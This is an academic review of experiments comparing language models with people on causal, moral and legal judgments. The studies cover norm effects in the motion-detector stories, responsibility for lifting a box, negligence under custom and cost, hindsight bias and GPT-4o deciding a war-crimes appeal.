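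For people, the "yes" rate is the share of participants who said "yes". For a model, it is the probability the model gives to "yes". If the model only returns an answer, the rate is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If people said "yes" to 60% of questions about abnormal events and 35% of questions about normal ones, the effect of abnormality would be 0.25, close to the effect Nie and colleagues found.

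The subtraction isolates the effect of abnormality only if the two groups of stories are otherwise alike. If most of the stories with abnormal events were also conjunctive, the estimated effect of abnormality would be partly due to structure. Nie and colleagues argue that the mix should be close to random because the stories come from many papers with different aims, but they accept that their selection could have biased the estimates. The formula also averages over both structures, so inflation in conjunctive stories and deflation in disjunctive ones would partly cancel out.

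With those limits, the models varied widely. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, was even more inclined than people to pick abnormal events as causes, while three smaller models showed no such tendency. People, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude were more inclined to name a cause in stories about rules than in stories about what usually happens. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed a strong tendency in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence against the idea that blame drives those two models' causal answers, since an improbable event is usually nobody's fault.

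Nie and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognise these features when asked directly. They gave text-davinci-002, the predecessor of text-davinci-003, the relevant passage of each story and a few worked examples. It identified the type of norm correctly 97.3% of the time and distinguished abnormal events from normal ones 80.0% of the time. It distinguished conjunctive from disjunctive structures only 74.7% of the time, compared with the 67.3% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. A model that struggles to tell the structures apart is unlikely to inflate causal ratings in one and deflate them in the other.

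### Moral answers shift more than causal ones

Two of the MoCa results seem to separate moral judgment from causal judgment. In one test, the researchers began each story with one of 25 short descriptions of a person, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist". Text-davinci-003's agreement with people ranged from 37.2% with the worst persona to 42.7% with the best on the causal stories, and from 18.5% to 37.1% on the moral stories. The ranges for text-davinci-002 were almost the same.

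Scores on the 62 moral stories should vary more by chance than scores on the 144 causal stories, but only by a factor of about 1.5, and the moral range was more than three times as wide as the causal range. The choice of personas may explain some of the remaining difference. Nie and colleagues drew them from groups with political or ideological themes, which are more relevant to moral judgments than to causal ones. Personas such as an engineer or an insurance investigator might have changed the causal answers more.

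An automatic search for better prompts supported a similar conclusion. The researchers showed a model five stories with people's answers, attributed the answers to a person named James, and had the model complete a description of him. For the moral stories, the best description was "James is a consequentialist", someone who judges acts by their results. It raised text-davinci-002's agreement with people from 32.3% to 40.4%. For the causal stories, the model described James as a good student or a very logical person, and these descriptions made almost no difference to agreement. The descriptions apparently present the moral answers as reflecting James's outlook and the causal answers as correct.

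The other result concerns text-davinci-003, which OpenAI made from text-davinci-002 by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. From the earlier model to the later one, agreement with people rose from 37.8% to 41.3% on the causal stories and fell from 32.3% to 20.2% on the moral stories. The 95% margins are wide, at 5.6 points either way for both causal figures, 8.1 for the first moral figure and 7.3 for the second. The causal rise is well within the margin of error. The moral fall is only slightly larger than the margin of error for the difference, assuming the two scores are independent.

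Much of the fall may reflect greater confidence more than worse moral judgment. People were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories but only 46 of the 144 causal ones, so a model that never gives a near-even answer can match people on at most 53% of the moral stories, compared with 68% of the causal ones. Text-davinci-003's probabilities were further from people's than its predecessor's in both sets, as would happen if training had made it more confident. Nie and colleagues also measured how well each model separated the stories people clearly answered "yes" from those they clearly answered "no", on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On this measure, the moral score fell only from 0.67 to 0.61, while the causal score rose from 0.61 to 0.67.

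Even if both results are real, they don't show that the models have separate concepts of cause. Whether someone may sacrifice one life to save several depends on values as well as on what causes what. A persona or training could change the values without changing the representation of causation, so these results are consistent with all three views. A better test would be to ask a model who caused the harm in a story and who is to blame for it, then check whether a persona changes only the answer about blame.

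### Four models and the motion detector

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment of Icard and colleagues on four models from 2023: GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. They collected 100 ratings from each model across the original four stories, or about 25 for each combination of rule and structure. They told the models to answer with only a number from 1 to 7.

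When the outcome needed both people, all four models rated Billy as more of a cause if he broke a rule. This effect, called abnormal inflation, ranged from *d* = 0.24 to *d* = 3.26. For Claude 2.1, the 95% interval included zero, so the effect could be due to chance. The effect for people is about *d* = 1.15, calculated from Icard and colleagues' averages and the spread of answers that Almeida and colleagues report.

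The models differed when one person was enough to produce the outcome. In these cases, people's ratings fell by about 0.47 on the same scale if Billy broke a rule.

| Model | Effect of the broken rule when one person is enough (*d*) | 95% interval | Correlation with people's ratings over all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.20 | 0.58 to 1.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.08 to 1.35 | 0.24 |
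| Llama 2 Chat 70b | −0.33 | −0.91 to 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 | −1.44 to 0.19 | −0.01 |

GPT-4 was the only model whose ratings correlated significantly with people's, but it showed this effect in the opposite direction. Claude 2.1 came closest to the human effect, even though its ratings overall did not correlate significantly with people's. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would have picked GPT-4 as the most humanlike model and missed that it reversed the effect.

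GPT-4 and Gemini Pro behaved as if they rated someone as more of a cause because that person deserved blame. GPT-4 also took causal structure into account, since its inflation was significantly larger when both people were needed. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would produce this pattern. It is 1 for each arrival when the detector needs two people and 1/2 when it needs one, so a model that multiplied blame by responsibility and added the result to its causal rating would inflate the rating in both cases, but twice as much when both people were needed. Such a model would have a core causal concept shared across domains and would adjust its ratings for moral blame.

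GPT-4's other answers fit this account less well. Whenever nobody broke a rule, it answered 4, the midpoint of the scale, for both structures. If it started from a causal rating and then adjusted it for blame, the starting rating should have depended on the detector, as people's ratings of an obedient Billy did. GPT-4 may have had no such rating to adjust, or it may have declined to take a position when nothing distinguished Billy from Suzy, since the midpoint was labelled "neither agree nor disagree". We can't tell which without explanations for its answers.

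For Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with both deflation and no effect of the rule in disjunctive cases. Even so, the rule's effect differed significantly between the two structures in both models. That makes it unlikely that a broken rule simply added a fixed amount to their causal judgments, and a model that had merely learned to associate misconduct with the word "cause" would not show such a difference. The models may have simulated what would have happened if Billy had obeyed, as Icard and colleagues think people do, or they may have counted a broken rule only when the outcome depended on it.

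To explain the results for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, Almeida and colleagues suggest that these models may moralise causation more than people do, pay less attention to structure, or reason differently about the two structures. Inattention to structure cannot fully explain GPT-4's results, given its larger inflation in conjunctive cases. Some of the moralising may come from later stages of training. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that fine-tuning strengthened every tested model's tendency to call harmful side effects intentional.

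### Memorised stories and uniform answers

Icard and colleagues published their stories in 2017, so the models' training data may include both the stories and the results. A model could then reproduce people's answers without making any causal judgment. Almeida and colleagues accept that some of their material is open to this objection, especially their replications of older and much-cited studies. They reply that the models also matched people closely on some very recent or still unpublished material, including stories about deception, so a model can reproduce an experiment's result without having been trained on it.

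The causation results test more directly whether the models had memorised the published finding. A model that had memorised it would show deflation, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro showed the opposite. They may still have learned the simpler and better-known finding that people pick out rule-breakers as causes. Memorisation could explain why Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned towards deflation, but then their ratings should also have followed people's across the different stories, and neither model's did so reliably.

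In all four combinations of rule and structure, people's ratings varied more than any model's. Less spread means a larger *d* for the same difference in ratings. A one-point difference gives *d* = 0.5 if the spread is 2 points and *d* = 1 if it is 1 point. So an inflation of 3.26 doesn't mean that a rule moved a model's average rating almost three times as far as it moved people's. Almeida and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from GPT-4 by raising its temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, but it still gave the same rating every time when nobody broke a rule.

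They argue that uniformity cannot account for how GPT-4 and Gemini Pro differ from people. They are right about the disjunctive cases, because a smaller spread can magnify an effect but cannot reverse it. Uniformity does limit what the intervals mean, because a hundred ratings from one model show how much its answers vary when it rereads the same four stories, but show little about how it would respond to new ones. When Nie and colleagues sampled ten answers from chat models for a few of their stories, they got the same answer every time, so they collected only one answer per story after that.

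### Newer models and longer reasoning

Newer models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, but this has done little to bring their causal judgments closer to people's. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) combines some of the MoCa stories with questions about necessary and sufficient causes. In one question, someone adds a chemical to a tank drop by drop until it overflows, and the model must decide whether the last drop was necessary for the overflow. Random guessing scores 38.0% on the combined task. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, scored 54.0%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 54.5% and 54.0%. On a task that involved counting objects in long lists, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 6.5% and o3-mini scored 90.0%.

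The top scores are low partly because Kazemi and colleagues revised each task until two reference models scored below 70%. The causal stories may also be hard because a model must predict how a group of participants voted on Billy, and it can't work that out by taking more care, as it can when counting objects. Gemini 2.0 Flash was further above chance on the questions about necessary and sufficient causes, where it scored 71% and chance is 50%, than on the causal stories, which ask what people would call a cause, where it scored 45% and chance is about 33%. Kazemi and colleagues did not separate the stories by rule and structure, so we cannot tell from their scores whether newer models inflate or deflate.

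Some recent methods raise agreement by giving models the norm effect as an instruction. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) includes a prompt for small models judging a similar set of causal stories. According to the prompt, ordinary people call something "the cause" if it was abnormal, unexpected or prohibited, and usually don't if it was normal or permitted. A model that scores well with this prompt has followed a rule that researchers wrote. The rule also leaves out causal structure, so a model that followed it exactly would call a disobedient Billy the cause with either detector.

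### Causal structure first, norms second

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of a shared core with adjustments into an explicit procedure. In this method, HCR-Reasoner (first called AC-Reason), a language model reads a story and lists the events, whether each one happened and in what order. It then estimates whether each possible cause was necessary for the outcome, was sufficient for it, met Halpern's definition of an actual cause, broke a norm, and involved an agent knowingly bringing about a foreseeable bad outcome. Fixed rules turn these estimates into a verdict.

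| The model's estimate of the event's causal role | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Both necessary and sufficient | It is a cause |
| Sufficient but not necessary | If the sufficient events happened at different times, the earliest is the cause. If they happened together, the one with the most responsibility is, judged by norms and intentions |
| An actual cause but not sufficient | It is a cause if it broke a norm or was intended. Otherwise, it is a cause only if its timing gives it more responsibility than every other event |
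| Not an actual cause | It is not a cause |

In one of their examples, Janet forgets to oil a factory machine. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil it. She notices that Janet hasn't, but doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks. Either woman could have prevented this, so each omission was necessary but not sufficient for the breakdown. Kate broke no norm, because oiling the machine was not her job, but she knew what she was doing. The procedure therefore counts her omission as a cause, and so did people.

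When the motion detector needs two people, the procedure counts Billy as a cause if he disobeys. It does not count him as one if he obeys, because he broke no norm, had no reason to expect the alarm, and arrived at the same time as Suzy. When one person is enough, it counts him as a cause either way, because he bears the most responsibility if he disobeys and is tied with Suzy if he obeys. These four verdicts match the majority answers in the *Causal Stories* data. But nothing in the procedure makes a disobedient Billy less of a cause than an obedient one. It can do without this deflation because it answers only "yes" or "no", and a drop in people's ratings changes that answer only if it crosses the halfway mark.

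To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built a set of 1,093 stories. They started with 133 from an existing collection with answers based on human experiments, added 30 by asking about a different event in the same story, and had GPT-4o rewrite these in new settings to produce 930 more. Always answering "yes" would score 53.8%. The method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.8% to 71.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 57.1% to 69.7%. Asking models to think step by step did not reliably improve accuracy. Four people who answered a sample of 100 stories averaged 65.75%.

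The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time to find out which of them helped.

| Model | Story alone | With events listed | With causal roles and norms estimated | With the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 58.3% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% |

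For most models, nearly all of the improvement came from the fixed rules. Estimating necessity, sufficiency and norm-breaking did not improve GPT-4o's performance when it had to combine the estimates itself. One interpretation is that these models can recover the causal structure and spot the broken norm but do not combine them as people do.

The gains on the rewritten stories may show only that the model can label features and apply rules. Zhang and colleagues checked that the correct answer to every rewritten story followed from its labelled features under their own rules, so a model that labelled every feature correctly and applied those rules would get all of these stories right, whether or not people would agree with the answers. The gains on the original stories are better evidence because those answers came from experiments with people. On the 141 causal questions in the original collection,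 GPT-4 improved from 62.5% to 74.6%. But the researchers had studied and labelled the original stories themselves, so their rules may fit these stories better than new ones.

Zhang and colleagues also analyzed how much each of a model's estimates contributed to its accuracy. The accuracy of GPT-4, the best-scoring model, depended heavily on its estimates of necessity (the but-for test) and very little on whether it had correctly identified actual causes. They suspect that it was taking shortcuts. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the estimates roughly as intended.

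The rules' success suggests that a shared core adjusted for norms can reproduce many of people's yes-or-no verdicts. It doesn't show that any model works this way on its own, because the researchers built the separation between structure and norms into the method. If anything, the low scores without the rules suggest that the models were doing something else.

### Causes without people or rules

Another way to separate structure from norms is to leave norms out. Philosophers have long tested definitions of causation on neuron diagrams, which show a few simple units that can fire. An arrow from one unit to another means the first makes the second fire, and a line ending in a dot means the first stops the second from firing. The diagrams contain no people, rules or harm, so nobody can be blamed.

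Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned 25 of these diagrams into text and asked models whether the last unit fired and what caused it to fire or not. One diagram shows what philosophers call early preemption. Units C and A both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would have made E fire through another unit, B, but C blocks B. Most people say that C, not A, caused E to fire. The but-for test gives the wrong answer because, without C, A would have made E fire. Halpern's definition gives the right answer because it lets us hold B at its actual value, not firing, and E then depends on C.

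Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered 14 of the 25 diagrams fully correctly, 9 partly correctly and 2 wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 answered 10 fully correctly and 15 partly correctly, while o3-mini answered 2 fully correctly, 11 partly correctly and 12 wrongly. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 thus identified at least some of the causes in nearly every diagram, including kinds of case where the but-for test fails.

The test is small, and the standard for a correct answer is open to dispute. Vervoort and Nikolaev judged the answers against the verdicts in a 2013 textbook by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, their own intuitions for new diagrams, and a definition of cause they devised after seeing how well the models did. The models may also have learned some of the answers from the philosophical literature, which discusses early preemption at length and often with the same letters. The researchers' own variations on the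 textbook diagrams reduce that risk but don't remove it.

Two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were also tested on causal stories. DeepSeek-R1 gave no completely wrong answers about the diagrams, but it scored only 57.1% on the stories of Zhang and colleagues, barely better than always answering "yes". It did far better than o3-mini on the diagrams, but the two were level on the task of Kazemi and colleagues. Skill at tracing causes through a diagram therefore seems to be a poor guide to how closely a model will match people's judgments about stories. This is easier to explain if matching those judgments takes more than causal structure, such as a norm adjustment, although the tests also differ in length, wording and scoring.

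The motion-detector stories could connect the two kinds of test, because their structures are easy to draw as neuron diagrams. The last unit needs two signals to fire in the conjunctive case and only one in the disjunctive case. Researchers could give a model each structure as a diagram, as a story without orders, and as a story in which Billy disobeys orders. If the model's answers to the diagrams and the plain stories matched, and only the orders changed them, that would be much better evidence that it judges causes by their structure and then adjusts for norms than any score for agreement with people.

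## How models assign responsibility and legal fault

A careful driver who hits a child running into the road causes harm without being at fault. People can also be at fault without causing the harm. If plant B's managers skip a required inspection that would have found nothing wrong, they are careless, but doing the inspection would not have saved the fish. Most tests of how language models assign responsibility use questions about blame, credit or negligence, so they measure how models judge conduct and only indirectly how models judge causes.

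Models give different answers to questions about conduct, harm and fault. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on a story about allocating healthcare between patients. On a seven-point scale, models gave average ratings of 5.38 for responsibility for behaviour (people gave 5.95), 3.89 for responsibility for disease (people gave 5.17) and 2.90 for fault (people gave 4.84). The models' ratings were close to people's on responsibility for behaviour but much lower on fault. This pattern is consistent with all three views of causal concepts.

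### Lifting a box together

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, used a task that separates how hard people try from how much they achieve. Two contestants in a fictional game show try to lift a box together. Each has a strength from 1 to 10, which is the most force they can exert, and puts in between 0% and 100% effort. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, and the two lift the box if their combined force is at least its weight.

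The researchers described 55 such lifts to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4. Each description gave both contestants' strength, effort and force, the weight of the box and the result. The two contestants had the same strength, effort or force. The models rated from 0 to 10 how much blame each contestant deserved for a failure, or how much credit for a success.

Xiang and colleagues compared the ratings with seven formulas from research on human judgment, known as cognitive models. Three use only a contestant's actual contribution (force, strength or effort). Three use counterfactual contributions, meaning what would have happened if someone had made more or less effort. The seventh, the ensemble, averages effort with one of the counterfactual formulas. The formulas have no adjustable parameters, so they did not need fitting to the ratings.

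Suppose that Ana has a strength of 4 and makes 75% effort, while Ben has a strength of 10 and makes 30% effort. Each exerts 3 units of force, so together they fail to lift a box that weighs 8. Ana could not have changed the outcome, because her full effort would have raised the total only to 7. Ben could have changed it by making at least 50% effort. Under the formula, his chance of changing the outcome is the share of higher effort levels, from 31% to 100% in one-point steps, at which the lift succeeds. This is 51 of 70 levels, or 0.73.

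The table shows the blame each formula would assign to Ana and Ben, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how closely each formula matched GPT-4's ratings. The correlations used to measure that match come from *Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by the same researchers.

| Formula | What raises the blame | Ana | Ben | Match with GPT-4's blame | Match with GPT-4's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Exerting less force | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
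| Strength | Being stronger | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.41 |
| Effort | Making less effort | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Own counterfactual | Being able to change the outcome | 0.00 | 0.73 | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| Partner's counterfactual | Having a partner who could not change it | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Both counterfactuals | The average of the two rows above | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble | The average of effort and both counterfactuals | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

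People's ratings correlated with the ensemble at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. People would blame Ben far more than Ana. When two contestants had exerted the same force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one, who had held back. All three language models treated them about equally. When two contestants had made the same effort, people treated them about equally, while the models gave the stronger one more credit and less blame.

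Force explained the models' ratings best overall. It correlated with blame at 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for GPT-4, and with credit at 0.80, 0.58 and 0.82, respectively. The models agreed well with people about successes (0.79 or higher) but much less about failures (from −0.11 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.46 for GPT-4).

In a second experiment, the models decided how large a bonus to give each contestant. The contestants had not known about the bonus, so they could not have been working for it. The bonuses people gave followed effort almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes. The bonuses the models gave again followed force, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.95.

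### Producing a result and making a difference

Xiang and colleagues connect the models' reliance on force to production theories of causation, in which a cause brings about its effect through a process such as pushing or lifting. In counterfactual theories, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose two contestants lift a box that weighs 5 units, each exerting a force of 6. The box would still have risen if either had let go, so neither is a cause under the but-for test, as in the river case where either plant's discharge is enough. On a production theory, both are causes because both lifted the box.

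Production is a less natural explanation for how models assign blame, because nobody's force produces a failed lift. Under the force formula, contestants get more blame the further their force falls below a fixed maximum of 10. The formula compares what happened with an alternative that may be impossible, as it is for Ana, whose strength is 4. A language model whose ratings follow this formula may simply be assigning less blame as the force figure in its prompt rises.

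The claim that models use actual "rather than" counterfactual contributions holds mainly for blame, because the evidence for successes hardly favours force over counterfactuals. In the follow-up study of ten models from three companies, GPT-4o's credit ratings correlated at 0.72 with the formula that uses both contestants' counterfactuals and at 0.58 with force. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.79.

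Two of the ten models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, assigned more blame to contestants who exerted more force, as if assigning credit. Larger models generally agreed more with people about failures. Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at judging whether more effort would have made a failed lift succeed than whether less effort would have made a successful lift fail.

The task format may also matter, because the prompt states each contestant's force but the models had to calculate what would have happened at other effort levels, and they had to reply immediately with a number. Models that reason at length before answering might use counterfactuals more. All ten models were released in 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models.

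People and models may also disagree more about what deserves credit than about what caused the result. Xiang and colleagues point out that effort signals a willingness to help, which people value in a teammate. Someone could think that Ana and Ben contributed equally to the lift and still give Ana more credit for trying harder. The researchers did not ask who caused the lift to succeed or fail, so the experiment does not show whether models and people disagree about causation.

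### Neglected alternatives and broken rules

Icard and colleagues attribute people's norm effect to their imagining alternatives in which everyone obeys the rules. If models give little weight to such alternatives, their norm effects need another explanation, such as a learned association between misconduct and blame. GPT-4's ratings of Billy in the motion-detector stories only partly fit that explanation, because his disobedience raised his ratings more when it took both people to set off the alarm than when one was enough.

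The box and motion-detector results are compatible if models rely more on facts stated in the prompt, such as a broken rule, the number of people a detector needs or a contestant's force, than on alternatives they have to work out. This is only a conjecture, since the experiments used different versions of GPT-4 and asked different questions. Researchers could test it by adding a rule to the box task that all contestants must try as hard as they can. If the models then blamed Ben more than Ana, they would be responding to a stated rule but not to the unstated expectation that teammates try hard.

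### What counts as careless

In law, negligence means failing to take reasonable care. An influential test, the Hand formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. If a $10,000 filter would remove a 2% chance of a million-dollar fish kill, it would save $20,000 on average, so a plant that does without it is negligent. Courts also consider what others in the same position usually do, but they treat custom as evidence of reasonable care and not as the standard itself.

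When ordinary people judge negligence, they seem to give more weight to whether others take a precaution than to whether it is worth its cost. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger gave people four accident stories in which someone had not taken a precaution. He varied whether 90% or 10% of people take it, and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. Participants decided whether the person was negligent and rated their confidence, and Jaeger combined the two answers into a 21-point score. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment with seven models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

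Arbel presented each story in a fresh session, so that a model could not adjust its answer to match an earlier one. The models played ordinary people with a specified age, education, income and political outlook in one set of runs, and answered without a persona in another. The experiment yielded 5,529 usable answers.

| Who judged | Increase in negligence score when the precaution is common | Increase when it is worth its cost | Ratio |
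|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 (not statistically significant) | 4.5 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 |

As with people, custom affected the models' judgments more than cost did. With personas, this was true of every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mistral Medium came closest to people, with increases of 7.42 for custom and 1.69 for cost. Arbel concludes that the models have learned how people actually judge conduct, not just what legal texts recommend.

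That conclusion is reasonable about the order of the two effects, but the models also gave cost far more weight than people did. Arbel suggests the models may have learned this from legal sources, or that people do care about cost and Jaeger's experiment was too small to show it. A larger human study would probably not close the whole gap, since the 95% interval for people ends at 2.56, below the models' average of 4.41.

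Without the personas, which tell a model to answer as an ordinary person would, custom had only a slightly larger effect than cost. The ranking also depends on the amounts Jaeger chose. A change from 10% to 90% covers most of the possible range for custom, but a larger difference in cost might have had a larger effect.

The experiment varied how common and how expensive a precaution was, but not whether it would have prevented the accident. These are separate questions, since a court can find that a company was careless and still find that the accident would have happened anyway. So even if the models judged negligence exactly as people do, that would tell us little about their concept of cause.

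### Hindsight and the purpose of a rule

Two older sets of experiments by Almeida and colleagues tested other influences on judgments of fault, using the same four models from 2023 as the motion-detector experiment.

One set concerned hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened. The procedure followed a design by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń. The models first estimated the chance of a bad outcome and then learned whether it had occurred. They then rated its probability, how much reason the character had to expect it, and the character's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

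Learning of a bad outcome raised people's ratings by at most *d* = 0.83. It raised all six ratings from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, by between *d* = 1.43 and *d* = 5.97. Gemini Pro showed significant effects only on the two probability questions (*d* = 3.00 and 2.70), but it gave just 28 valid responses. The largest effect in the models was about seven times the largest in people, and the smaller spread of the models' ratings explains only part of the difference.

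When people saw the good and bad outcomes together, most of the differences became small, although they still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one. GPT-4 similarly rated the character as equally negligent in both cases but more blameworthy when harm occurred. This is a defensible way to separate fault from its consequences, because the character acted the same way in both cases but caused harm in only one.

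The other models did not consistently follow this pattern. For Claude 2.1, comparing the outcomes reduced the effect on negligence from *d* = 5.77 to 1.73 but increased the effect on blame from 4.47 to 6.37. Most of Llama 2's effects grew with comparison. The standard of fault a model appears to apply can therefore depend on whether it is given one case or two. Similarly, the green cap affected people's causal ratings mainly when they read only one version.

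Almeida and colleagues also asked when a rule counts as broken. Their stories varied whether someone violated a rule's wording, whether they violated its purpose, and whether that purpose was morally good or bad. Among the human participants, 127 law students in Ireland, violating the purpose raised ratings of rule-breaking by 2.02 points when the purpose was good and by a statistically insignificant 0.35 when it was bad. All four models also gave more weight to good purposes, and GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92.

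This makes the norm effect harder to interpret. Suppose plant B follows the wording of its permit but defeats the permit's purpose. A model might be more likely to judge that B broke the rule if the purpose was to protect fish than if it was to protect plant A from competition. Moral judgment would then affect whether the model judged there to be a violation, before anyone asked it what killed the fish. Experiments on broken rules and causation should therefore check whether the model judges that the rule was broken.

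### GPT-4o as an appeals judge

Models in the negligence experiment received no statement of the law. In *Judge AI*, by contrast, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o extensive legal materials and asked it to decide an appeal. They repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 students.

The appeal came from a war crimes case in which a trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he supported. The central question was whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had directed his support towards the crimes. One version of the materials included a precedent that did not require this, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other included a precedent that did, which favoured reversal.

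The experiment also varied how sympathetic the defendant was. One regretted the violence of the war and later worked for reconciliation, while the other showed no remorse and publicly mocked the court. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The percentages below follow from the differences and regression results they report.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o upheld the conviction | Judges | Students |
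|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning it decides by legal rules and disregards considerations outside the law. They note that it resembled the students more than the judges.

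The table also shows that this description has limits. GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal, and followed that precedent less often than the students did. It differed greatly from the judges in only one version of the case, and this difference is based on only a few judges, because the 31 were spread across four versions.

GPT-4o's approach was hard to change with instructions. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, the defendant's character still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. Sympathy affected its answers only when they asked it to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

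They also ran the experiment on newer models. In 12 of 14 further runs, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Models received all the documents in full in eight runs. The defendant's character had some effect in four of these, but in one of those four the effect was in the opposite direction from the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such effect at either setting they tried.

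In the original experiment, Posner and Saran shortened only the trial judgment and the precedent. GPT-4o received the full text of the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which contained the details about the defendant's character. It is therefore doubtful that the shortening caused the experiment to miss an effect of sympathy, as Posner and Saran suggest it may have.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a car accident case in which it had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Only Kansas capped damages, so the choice affected how much the injured person could recover. The experiment varied the forum's legal test, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the formalist pattern held in further experiments, while human judges reached inconsistent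 results in the car accident case.

Neither case tests whether a model can identify a cause. Specific direction concerns whether the defendant's support was aimed at the crimes, and support can make a crime possible without being aimed at it. The experiment varied what the law required, not whether the atrocities would have happened without the support. The case in *Silicon Formalism* is even further from causation, since the question was which state's law to apply.

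### Lay habits or legal doctrine?

Arbel's results suggest that models judge negligence somewhat as ordinary people do, while Posner and Saran's suggest that models follow doctrine more closely than judges do. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because custom is legitimate evidence of reasonable care and a model can consider it while still following the law. In the appeal, by contrast, the defendant's later remorse had no obvious bearing on the disputed legal question.

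The prompts also differed. Arbel used personas to ask for an ordinary person's view and supplied no legal authorities. Posner and Saran cast GPT-4o as a judge and gave it a precedent that addressed the disputed point. When Arbel removed the personas, the models gave cost more weight, which brought their answers closer to legal doctrine. The same model could therefore plausibly give a lay answer or a legal one, depending on its instructions.

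Arbel's study of a hidden fee supports the same conclusion. Eight models rated whether a customer had consented to the fee, whether it was fair and whether a court would enforce it. Five gave ratings closer to those of laypeople than to those of legally trained respondents. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium, were closer to the legally trained group. With so few models, the split could easily be due to chance.

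A model could show this flexibility while having only one concept of cause. A lawyer, for example, can explain both what neighbours would think of plant B and what a court would decide, while relying on one account of how the fish died. To compare the roles fairly, researchers could ask the same model to assess the same negligence stories as a layperson and as a judge, with and without an instruction that custom is not decisive. If its answers about carelessness changed but its answers about what would have prevented the accident did not, that would favour a shared core concept of cause.

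### The missing tests of legal causation

Courts assess but-for cause and proximate cause in separate steps, and tests of models could use the same design. According to *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), the legal scholar Richard Wright argued that the factual inquiry into causation should not depend on policy.

There appears to be no published experiment that tests a model on these steps by varying but-for dependence, an intervening act or the foreseeability of the harm. Several projects test related abilities. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks, includes a causality task about the kind of evidence a court used to establish causation, such as statistics. A model could do well on it by recognising the language of statistical evidence, even if it could not tell whether an act caused an injury.

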